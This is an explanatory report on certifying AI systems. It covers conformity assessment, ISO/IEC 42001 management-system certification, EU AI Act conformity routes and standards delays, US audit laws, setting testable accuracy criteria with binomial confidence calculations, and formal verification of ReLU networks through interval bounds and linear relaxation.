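# Certifying AI systems against a standard: formal verification, compliance audits, certification marks and accreditation

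## What it means to certify an AI system

Certifying an AI system means having an independent body check the system, or the organisation behind it, against a standard and attest in writing to the result. A standard is a published document that sets requirements a system, process, person or organisation can meet or fail to meet. Certification is old and mostly routine outside AI. People buy kettles, medicines and ready meals without testing them because someone they have some reason to trust has already done so. Such independent checks are much less common for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders scrutinise AI systems less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

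The general term for such checking is conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. The term covers testing, inspection, audit and certification, including checks that show a product does not meet a requirement. An assessment made without a stated requirement is not a conformity assessment, even if it is useful.

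### Compliance and risk

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, divided the ways of checking AI into two types in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021). Compliance assurance compares a system with existing standards. Risk assurance is an open-ended examination of how the system works and what harm it might do.

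For a tool that ranks job applicants, an assessor doing compliance work might ask whether the developer tested it on every group of applicants that the standard lists, and whether the records show this. Both are yes-or-no questions. An assessor doing risk work would ask who could lose out if an employer used the tool, and would have to decide where to look and when to stop.

CDEI considers independent third parties essential to compliance assurance, both to write the standards and to check against them. In risk assurance, an outsider may bring expertise or a fresh view, but a developer's own staff can do the work, for instance through an impact assessment or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). CDEI complained that people kept turning to one kind of assurance when they needed the other. They called for impact assessments where a compliance check would do, which made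 common problems laborious to deal with, and they talked about audits as though an audit could settle open questions about harm.

A developer needs both. A system can pass every test in its requirements and still be dangerous because the requirements were wrong. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) observes that most software accidents trace back to flawed requirements rather than to coding or testing errors. A compliance check takes the requirements as given, so it will usually miss these flaws.

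CDEI put four methods in the compliance family: formal verification, business and compliance audit, certification, and accreditation.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a defined set. The property and the set of inputs together are called the specification. For an image classifier, the specification might be that no change of up to 1% in the brightness of any pixel alters the label on a particular photograph of a stop sign. A proof would cover all such changes, which no practical amount of testing could do. A single photograph altered within that limit that gets a different label would disprove the property, and such an input is called a counterexample. CDEI thinks formal verification suits only subject matter that can be measured objectively, which it says excludes fairness. That seems right because one cannot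 prove what fairness requires, although one could in principle prove that a ranking tool gives the same score to any two applications that differ only in the applicant's recorded sex.

A compliance audit is a systematic check of evidence to decide whether an organisation or system meets set requirements. The auditor records each failure to meet a specific requirement as a nonconformity and grades it major or minor. According to CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), business and compliance audits began as checks that financial statements were free of fraud and error, and regulators later extended the idea to tax and data protection.

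Accountants also supplied the template for the whole exercise. They ask for five elements, which CDEI's roadmap borrows for AI:

- three parties, namely the one responsible for the subject, the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the result
- an agreed subject matter
- suitable criteria
- sufficient and appropriate evidence
- a conclusion

For AI the criteria are usually the hard part.

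Certification and accreditation, the other two methods, both end in a formal statement by an outside body. A certifier states that something meets a standard, while an accreditor states that a certification body, laboratory or inspector can do a specified kind of work competently and impartially.

The word "audit" can be confusing because it also refers to bias audits, in which a tester submits inputs to a system and observes the outputs. This method comes from sociological experiments on discrimination, in which researchers submitted two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. CDEI classed the bias audit as risk assurance, which is right as long as the tester chooses what to measure and how much difference is too much.

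A rule can turn fairness from something an auditor has to judge into something an auditor can check. Suppose a regulator requires every vendor of hiring tools to compute the share of applicants from each ethnic group that the tool shortlists, and to divide it by the share for the most favoured group. The rule fixes the metric, so an auditor can check whether the vendor computed it correctly. If the rule also sets a minimum ratio of 0.8, the auditor can pass or fail the tool. A tool that shortlists 30% of one group and 40% of the most favoured group has a ratio of 0.75, and fails. Whoever wrote the rule made the judgement about fairness, so the auditor doesn't have to.

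### From the standard to the accreditation body

The four methods form a chain. A standards body publishes requirements. Someone gathers evidence, by proof, test or audit, that a client meets them. A certification body, the organisation that audits or tests the client, then decides whether to issue a certificate. ISO/IEC split this stage into a review of the evidence, a decision based on the review, and an attestation, the formal statement that the client has met the requirements. The certificate's scope is the set of activities, products and sites it covers. The public may learn of the result from a certification mark, a sign such as the BSI Kitemark that a firm may use only on goods or services certified under the mark owner's rules. Finally, an accreditation body, usually one per country, examines the certification body.

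The UK has had a complete chain of this kind for AI management systems since late 2025. A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records by which an organisation controls an activity, here the development or use of AI. ISO and IEC publish the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but do not certify organisations against it. BSI, a British certification body, audits clients against the standard and decides whether to certify them. UKAS, the national accreditation body, assessed BSI's technical capability during and after a pilot, then gave it the first UKAS accreditation for this work. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November.

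Each organisation in the chain must meet a different standard. The client must meet ISO/IEC 42001. The certification body must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifying management systems in general, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* adds ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the competence needed for AI. Accreditation bodies must meet ISO/IEC 17011. A reader who sees one of these numbers on a website can tell which type of organisation the claim is about.

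The chain can also be incomplete. A developer that proves a property of its own neural network has evidence and no certificate. A certification body may have no accreditation, since in most countries it is voluntary, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) notes. (The International Accreditation Forum, or IAF, was the worldwide association of accreditation bodies until it closed at the start of 2026.)

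In European Union law, a harmonised standard is a European standard, and a product that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the EU requirements the standard covers. A notified body is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated to carry out assessments that EU law requires.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify every assessment by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product, or an organisation checks itself. The assessment is still first-party if a consultant does it on the provider's behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the result. The ISO/IEC examples include customers who inspect a supplier, consumer groups, and regulators that enforce product law. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest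 in the result.

The name of an attestation depends on which party makes it. A first-party attestation is a declaration, a third-party attestation is a certification (or an accreditation, if it concerns an assessment body), and a second-party attestation has no special name. "Self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in terms, though writers on AI use it freely. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assesses a system that reads emotions from faces, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The paper concedes that this is not the conformity assessment the EU's AI Act requires. In ISO/IEC terms, it could support a declaration at most.

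Certification calls for an outsider because the company, which knows its system better than anyone, also has the strongest reason to pass it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Outsiders have no launch date to meet, but they often see only public information. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose giving independent auditors deep and secure access to non-public information, so that the auditors are both credible and well informed. CDEI took a similar view of the problem in 2021, saying that first- and second-party checks will often fail to justify trust because of AI suppliers' business interests.

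However, third-party status is a fairly weak guarantee. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A certification body that depends on its clients' fees can be independent in this sense and still struggle to be impartial.

### Four things one can certify

The IAF describes certification as an attestation about "products, processes, systems or persons". Certification bodies usually use "systems" to mean management systems, but in AI the word normally means software. So "a certified AI management system" is a claim about how an organisation runs its affairs, while "a certified AI system" is a claim about the technology.

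| Object | What the assessor examines | Example in AI | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The AI system itself | An assessment of a system under IEEE CertifAIEd, an ethics certification scheme | How the developer manages its other systems |
| Process | One defined procedure | A certified method for testing a model for bias | Whether the models that go through it are any good |
| Management system | An organisation's policies, roles, procedures and records | Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether any particular AI system is safe |
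| Person | An individual's knowledge, skills and experience | A lead auditor's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the person's employer meets the standard |

Mistaking one of these for another is probably the most common way to misread a certificate. The mistake predates AI, and ISO and IAF have published official notices about it. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* explains that this quality management standard covers an organisation's management system, not its products. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, the equivalent notice for food safety, says a certificate does not mean that the food is certified, that the producer will never have to recall any, or that the certification body has verified full compliance with the law.

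*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for extending ISO/IEC 42001 audits to AI that controls physical equipment, notes that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" may be a single department of a larger one. A valid certificate could therefore belong to a department whose products the customer does not buy. The FAQ adds that a newly formed company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational, provided its procedures are in place and it can show evidence of them.

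Certificates for people add to the confusion because they carry the same standard's number. In August 2026 UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB (2026) to certify individuals as lead auditors and lead implementers for ISO/IEC 42001. A consultancy could employ ten people with these certificates and have no certified management system. On the trade site *The Auditor Online*, Larrimer explains that a company may not call itself "ISO certified" but may say that it has an ISO 9001-certified management system. This wording helps a little because it names the standard and what was certified.

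### The shortage of things to measure against

Everything so far assumes a standard that an assessor can apply. In 2021, CDEI named the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance for AI, and it was not confident that the bodies then drafting them were aiming at "unambiguous, measurable standards". Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a system is "appropriately transparent", but they are much less likely to disagree about whether the provider has published the error rate for each age group. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI, requires each of its rules to be measurable and to have only two possible answers, compliant or non-compliant. Without such standards, CDEI argued, what people call an AI audit is closer to advice, which may be good but depends heavily on who gives it.

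Some kinds of standard are easier to write than others. CDEI distinguished foundational standards, which define terms; process standards, which set out good management practice; measurement standards, which fix how to compute a quantity; and performance standards, which set the threshold a system has to reach. It did not expect universal agreement on thresholds for many aspects of performance, since hospitals need far higher accuracy than most other settings. It therefore advised starting with process and measurement standards. The precedent was sustainability labelling, where early schemes certified farming practices because inspectors can observe those more easily than a farm's effect on the environment.

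AI has largely followed that course, which is why its best-developed certificates concern organisations. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) names IEEE CertifAIEd as one of only a few independent schemes that evaluate AI systems themselves for fairness and ethics. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that technical standards for AI were still developing and that it was unclear which ones AI systems and the people assuring them should have to meet. It did not cover the certification of AI products. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three first-year tasks for the consortium that followed in June 2026: a voluntary code of ethics for assurance practitioners, a framework of the skills they need, and a map of the information their clients should give them. None of these would set a threshold for an AI system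 to meet.

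## Choosing the standard and the route to a certificate

Before picking a standard, a company has to decide what claim the certificate should support. Suppose a firm sells software that checks emergency department chest X-rays and alerts staff to possible collapsed lungs. A hospital's purchasing office may ask whether the firm manages its AI work responsibly. The radiologists will care more about how many collapsed lungs the software misses, and the firm's lawyers need to know whether it can legally sell the software in the European Union. A certificate that satisfies one of these groups may be of little use to the others.

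A firm can start by writing down the claim it wants to make to customers, then look for a standard whose requirements would make that claim true. If the claim is "We assess the risks of our AI products before we release them," a suitable standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems. Meeting ISO/IEC 42001 would not establish a claim about the software itself, such as "Our software finds at least nine in ten collapsed lungs in adults."

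### Standards for the system itself

ISO and IEC have published documents on the robustness, bias and testing of AI systems, but fewer of them can be the basis for a certificate than their titles suggest. "TR" before a document's number marks a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so nothing can conform to it. "TS" marks a technical specification, which may contain requirements but usually covers a subject that is still developing.

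ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes where bias in AI systems comes from and how to measure it. An assessor can learn a lot from it, but a certificate of conformity to it would be meaningless. ISO/IEC TS 4213 specifies how to measure the performance of a classifier (a system that sorts inputs into categories) but sets no minimum score. Two laboratories that follow it should calculate the same figures from the same results. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adapts general software-testing standards to AI, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers mathematical proofs of robustness.

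A firm that wants to certify its system therefore usually has to take the measurement method from one document and the pass mark from somewhere else, such as a regulator, a buyer's contract or the rules of a certification scheme.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 contains

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It has the same skeleton as ISO 9001 and as ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, so a company that already holds one of those certificates can reuse many of its procedures. The first three clauses deal with scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation that claims conformity must meet all of them:

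- Clause 4 (context): decide what part the organisation plays, for instance as a developer or a user of AI, whose interests it has to consider, and which activities the management system covers.
- Clause 5 (leadership): have senior management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6 (planning): assess the risks, choose how to treat them, set objectives, and define a process for assessing the impact of AI systems on people and society.
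- Clause 7 (support): provide the resources, skilled staff and documents that the work needs.
- Clause 8 (operation): carry out the plans, and repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes.
- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): monitor results, run internal audits and have management review them.
- Clause 10 (improvement): correct nonconformities and deal with their causes.

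The main change from the older standards is the impact assessment, which has to cover how the system could affect individuals, groups and societies. A risk assessment could in principle cover only harm to the company, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer.

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk, under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires a process for recording where data came from. Annex B gives guidance on putting each control into practice.

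An organisation doesn't have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls its risks call for, then checks its list against the annex to see whether it has missed any it needs. It can also add its own controls. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, which justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A hospital that only uses the X-ray software could reasonably exclude most of the controls on development. If the firm that trained the software excluded the controls on data, a customer should want to know why.

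A buyer should ask for the statement of applicability along with the certificate, because two organisations can hold the same certificate but have quite different controls.

An organisation that adopts every control still sets its own pass marks. Annex A's control on verification and validation requires the organisation to define how it will check its AI systems and to specify criteria. The X-ray firm could conform even if it decided that finding 70% of collapsed lungs was enough, provided this was consistent with its own risk and impact assessments. The hospital would know that the firm had a criterion and applied it, but not whether the criterion was a good one.

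### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a test

Laws can leave just as much undecided. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article contains no figures. Before an assessor can pass or fail the X-ray software on accuracy, someone has to make five choices. The figures below are illustrative.

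**The metric.** Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a bad metric here. If 2 in every 100 patients have a collapsed lung, software that never raises an alert is 98% accurate. Sensitivity, the share of patients with a collapsed lung whom the software flags, is better. It has to be paired with specificity, the share of patients without a collapsed lung whom the software doesn't flag, because otherwise the software could pass by flagging everyone. The rest of the example uses sensitivity, but specificity works the same way.

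The threshold the software must meet, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%, should be based on how much harm a missed case does and how well the doctors on duty manage without the software. It can't be derived from statistics, and whoever sets it should write down the reasons.

**The test population.** The firm could test on adults who came to the emergency departments of five hospitals that supplied none of the training data. It should include every eligible patient over a set period, because hand-picked cases tend to be clear-cut. Two radiologists decide independently whether each patient has the condition, and a third settles disagreements.

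The threshold should also apply separately to each relevant group, such as women or patients over 75. Software that finds 97% of cases among 900 majority patients and 80% among 100 minority patients has an overall sensitivity of 95.3%, which hides the lower sensitivity for minority patients.

**The operating conditions** specify the X-ray machines, fixed or portable, and the image quality for which the result holds. They also make robustness testable. The assessor can rotate the test images by up to 5 degrees or reduce the exposure by 10%, run them again, and require that sensitivity falls by no more than two percentage points. This test shows robustness only to the alterations the assessor tries.

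**The confidence level.** A sample can flatter the software by luck. At a confidence level of 95%, software whose true sensitivity is only 90% must have no more than a 5% chance of passing. With n patients who have the condition, the largest number of misses the software may make is the largest k for which

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n − i) ≤ 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients out of n. For 100 patients the sum is 0.024 when k is 4 and 0.058 when k is 5. Four misses pass and five fail. Software that finds 95 of 100 collapsed lungs therefore fails a 90% requirement, which surprises people who have only looked at the percentages.

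Good software can also fail a test because the sample is too small. If the true sensitivity is 93%, the software has only a 16% chance of passing with 100 patients. With 1,000 patients the chance rises to about 95%, so a firm that is confident in its product should want the larger test.

However, software that fails should not be retested until it passes. Software at exactly 90% has a 2.4% chance of passing the 100-patient test once, but about a 21% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh samples. The criterion has to specify the sample size and software version in advance, and the report has to include every attempt.

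The main accuracy requirement might then read: "Version 3.2 detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs, at 95% confidence, in consecutive adult emergency patients at five hospitals that supplied no training data, on the listed X-ray machines." Two assessors with the same data should reach the same verdict, even if both think 90% is too low.

### The routes in the EU AI Act

The AI Act determines who must check a high-risk system. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because Annex III lists its use. Examples in the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The provider of a listed system may conclude that it poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, but must document that assessment and register the system.

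| System | Route | Does a notified body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes) | Internal control, Annex VI | No |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider chooses |
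| Other biometrics | Annex VII | Yes, or in some cases a public authority in its place |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added | It depends on the product law |

Under **internal control**, the procedure set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider carries out every check itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It then examines the AI system's technical documentation to judge whether the system meets Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If all three checks pass, the provider signs a declaration of conformity.

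In conformity assessment, this is called a first-party declaration. A vendor that advertises a recruitment tool as "certified under the AI Act" is therefore claiming something the Act doesn't provide for, unless the tool also falls into another category.

Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The provider applies and submits the documentation for both. The notified body may ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can access the training and test data where it needs them. It can access the model, including its parameters, only when other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then audits the quality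 management system periodically.

**Biometrics.** Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body: remote identification, sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted as a substitute, may choose internal control. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* it loses that choice if

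- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available
- it has applied the harmonised standard only in part or not at all
- common specifications exist and it has not applied them
- the Commission published the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

The provider can normally choose any notified body. If the system will be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or by EU institutions, a market surveillance authority (a public body that enforces product law) acts as the notified body instead.

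**Products under sector law.** The X-ray software is a medical device, so it goes through the assessment in medical device law. Article 43 adds the AI Act's requirements to that assessment so that the firm doesn't need two separate procedures. The amended article also adds an assessment of the quality management system under Article 17.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can avoid it only by also applying harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. If a system falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

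Some of these rules come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act. It rewrote the paragraph on products and removed machinery from the scheme. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Union also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of third-party assessments for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The rule excludes regulated products built on a company's own model, so among systems built on such models it mostly covers biometrics. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly.

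### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 40 gives the usual presumption of conformity to high-risk systems that follow a harmonised standard. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence. A provider can instead show compliance another way, but it then has to defend its own reading of words like "appropriate".

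A standard creates the presumption only after the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first requests the standard from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, whose committees write it. The Commission then reviews the text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes the reference. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such reference under the Act, so certification to it creates no presumption.

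This procedure gives considerable legal weight to texts that private committees write. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness about how the committees work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). That seems reasonable, since whoever sets a standard's threshold largely decides what "appropriate" means.

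### Where the EU stands in December 2026

The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026), the Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

The Commission has now cited one standard in the Official Journal, EN 18286:2026, which circulated in draft as prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026. A week later, the European Parliament listed the rest of the standards as still in development.

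EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17, which covers the provider's quality management system (BSI, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). It is therefore another standard for organisations. A provider of emotion recognition software could follow it fully and still have no harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness. Unless more standards or common specifications are available before the rules take effect, every provider of high-risk biometric systems will need outside assessment.

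The providers have time because the European Union postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its reasons included the delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

A system placed on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without any conformity assessment under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

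Notified bodies are the other bottleneck. *Notification*, a guide from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a national authority must notify the Commission and the other member states before a designated body may start work. The Commission lists these bodies in its public NANDO database, which a provider should check before planning a launch date.

The provider should also check what each body may assess. In 2026 the European Union introduced a list of codes for this, with separate codes for product laws, kinds of biometric system and underlying technologies. A body with the code for emotion recognition may therefore lack the one for generative AI. Agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) shares a code with other "emerging" technologies.

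Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess compliance with the AI requirements under their existing designation, provided the authorities have checked their competence and independence against certain requirements of the AI Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### American laws on independent audits

The best-known American laws on advanced AI rely more on disclosure than on outside checks. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by disclosing that. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill,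 SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from 2026.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. An early version required annual third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. New York City does require independent bias audits, but only of automated hiring tools.

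Other proposals would reward audits instead of requiring them. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not pass that year, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Supporters of the idea now usually call these bodies independent verification organisations. As introduced, the bill gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. This would give developers a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme's effectiveness would depend on how strictly the state policed the certifiers.

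Some states reward the use of a standard without requiring a certificate. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that could support a company's legal defence. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework. One such framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, which does not certify anyone against it. A company seeking this protection could make its case with its own records, though a certificate might help persuade a court.

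### Certificate or declaration

The X-ray test shows why a buyer might insist on a third party. Even an honest firm that tests its own software chooses the hospitals, decides which blurred images to leave out, and knows how many earlier attempts failed. An outside assessor can take those choices away from the firm, and can examine patient data and model details that the firm would not show a customer. One assessment can also serve fifty hospitals that would otherwise each have to run their own.

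Self-declaration is cheaper and faster, which matters for software that changes every few weeks. The provider's engineers also know the system's weaknesses, which an outsider may take months to learn. In the AI Act's recitals, the EU's legislators cited professional certifiers' limited experience outside product safety as a reason for most Annex III systems to use internal control. An inexperienced certifier working from a vague standard can add cost and create a false sense of security.

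However, the reliability of a provider's declaration depends on how likely someone is to check it. If a buyer or an authority can rerun the test, a provider that exaggerates risks being caught, and an outside certificate adds little. Third-party certification is most justified where the evidence is confidential and the people affected can't see the system's errors.

By that measure, the EU's choice of which AI systems need outside assessment is odd. Rejected job applicants and people refused loans cannot test the software used to assess them, yet both kinds of system go through internal control. The shortage of competent certifiers and usable standards is a good reason to start with internal control, but that reason weakens as both improve.

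## How to prove that a neural network meets a requirement

Formal verification covers every input in the specification, unlike a test on 1,000 patients, but someone must first write the requirement as mathematics. This is easy for "a 1% change in the brightness of any pixel never alters the label on this image" or "the controller never accelerates when an obstacle is less than 5 metres away". Nobody can do it for "finds nine in ten collapsed lungs", because no formula defines which images show a collapsed lung.

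The standard for this work is ISO/IEC 24029-2, the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It sets out a three-step method but doesn't set a pass mark. The assessor models the system precisely enough to capture everything it can do, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

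### Modelling the network

A trained neural network is already a mathematical function, so its file can serve as the model. ReLU networks are the easiest kind to verify. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active when z is positive, so that it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so that it outputs 0. If one knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula. Verification is difficult because different inputs activate different neurons.

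A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the methods work. Both inputs, x1 and x2, lie between −1 and 1:

z1 = x1 + x2, h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = x1 − x2, h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = h1 + h2

For the input (0.5, −1), z1 is −0.5 and z2 is 1.5, so h1 is 0, h2 is 1.5 and y is 1.5. Suppose a customer is considering three requirements for this network: y ≤ 3, y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 1.5.

### Stating the requirement

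The assessor first fixes the domain, the set of inputs for which the requirement must hold. ISO/IEC require clearly defined attributes for the domain, such as image size or the range of pixel values. For the small network, the domain is the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1.

**Stability** is how much the output stays the same when the inputs vary over the domain. A stability criterion must define the domain, the possible outputs and the stability the assessor expects. It must hold throughout the domain, not only on a test set.

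The usual stability requirement is local robustness, which concerns inputs close to one example. Let x be an X-ray image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let f_c(x) be the network's score for label c. If the network gives x the label c, it is locally robust at x when

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j and every image x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

Setting ε = 0.01 gives the 1% brightness requirement. A proof for one image applies only to that image, so a firm that runs the check on 1,000 test images should report how many checks ended in a proof, how many in a counterexample and how many in neither.

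A global requirement covers all valid inputs. It is practical when each input has a clear meaning, such as a speed or distance in an aircraft's collision avoidance system, because an engineer can state the valid range of each. It is much harder to use for a network that reads X-rays, because most combinations of pixel values don't look like an X-ray.

A **reachability** requirement specifies failure states to avoid or goal states to reach when a network controls something, such as a vehicle, over many steps. Let g(s) be the state one step after s, once the network has chosen an action and the environment has responded. For a set of starting states S, a set of failure states F and a limit of T steps, the requirement to avoid failure is that no sequence s, g(s), g(g(s)), ... starting in S enters F within T steps. If the environment is partly random, the requirement instead limits the probability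 of entering F. In both cases, the assessor needs a model of the environment as well as of the network.

The standard also covers sensitivity (how much the output varies) and relevance (which inputs matter most). A limit such as y ≤ 3 is a sensitivity requirement. Local robustness can take the same form. For each wrong label j, the assessor adds a final layer that computes f_j − f_c, the score for j minus the score for the correct label c, and proves that this difference is always negative. Most verification work therefore consists of finding an upper or lower limit for one number.

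Verification tools normally take the requirement in reverse, as a description of a counterexample. The usual notation is VNN-LIB, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) revise in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. In the older version 1.0, which numbers inputs and outputs from zero, the core of the query for y ≤ 2.5 could be:

```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 2.5))
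```

The answer "unsat" means that no input fits the description, so y is always below 2.5. The answer "sat" should come with an input that does fit. A beginner who writes the requirement itself in the last line, instead of its negation, will learn only whether some input meets the requirement.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range of values through the network one layer at a time. For a layer z = Wx + b, the highest possible z combines the positive weights with the highest inputs and the negative weights with the lowest:

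z_max = W⁺x_max + W⁻x_min + b

z_min = W⁺x_min + W⁻x_max + b

Here W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The ReLU then turns any negative endpoint into 0.

In the small network, z1 and z2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove any of the three requirements, because the method treats h1 and h2 as though they could both be 2 at once. h1 is 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h2 is 2 only at (1, −1).

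Interval bounds can be much wider than the true output range, even for a small network. In an example from *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), they put the output between −56 and 32, while the true range is −33.0 to 18.89. In deep networks, the excess width tends to grow with every layer.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between ℓ and u, there are three cases, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*:

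- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and h = 0.
- If ℓ ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and h = z.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (ℓ, 0) and (u, u). In the small network ℓ = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so h ≤ 0.5z + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

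This proves y ≤ 3, which is tighter than interval bounds give, because x2 subtracts from one neuron the same amount it adds to the other and so cancels out.

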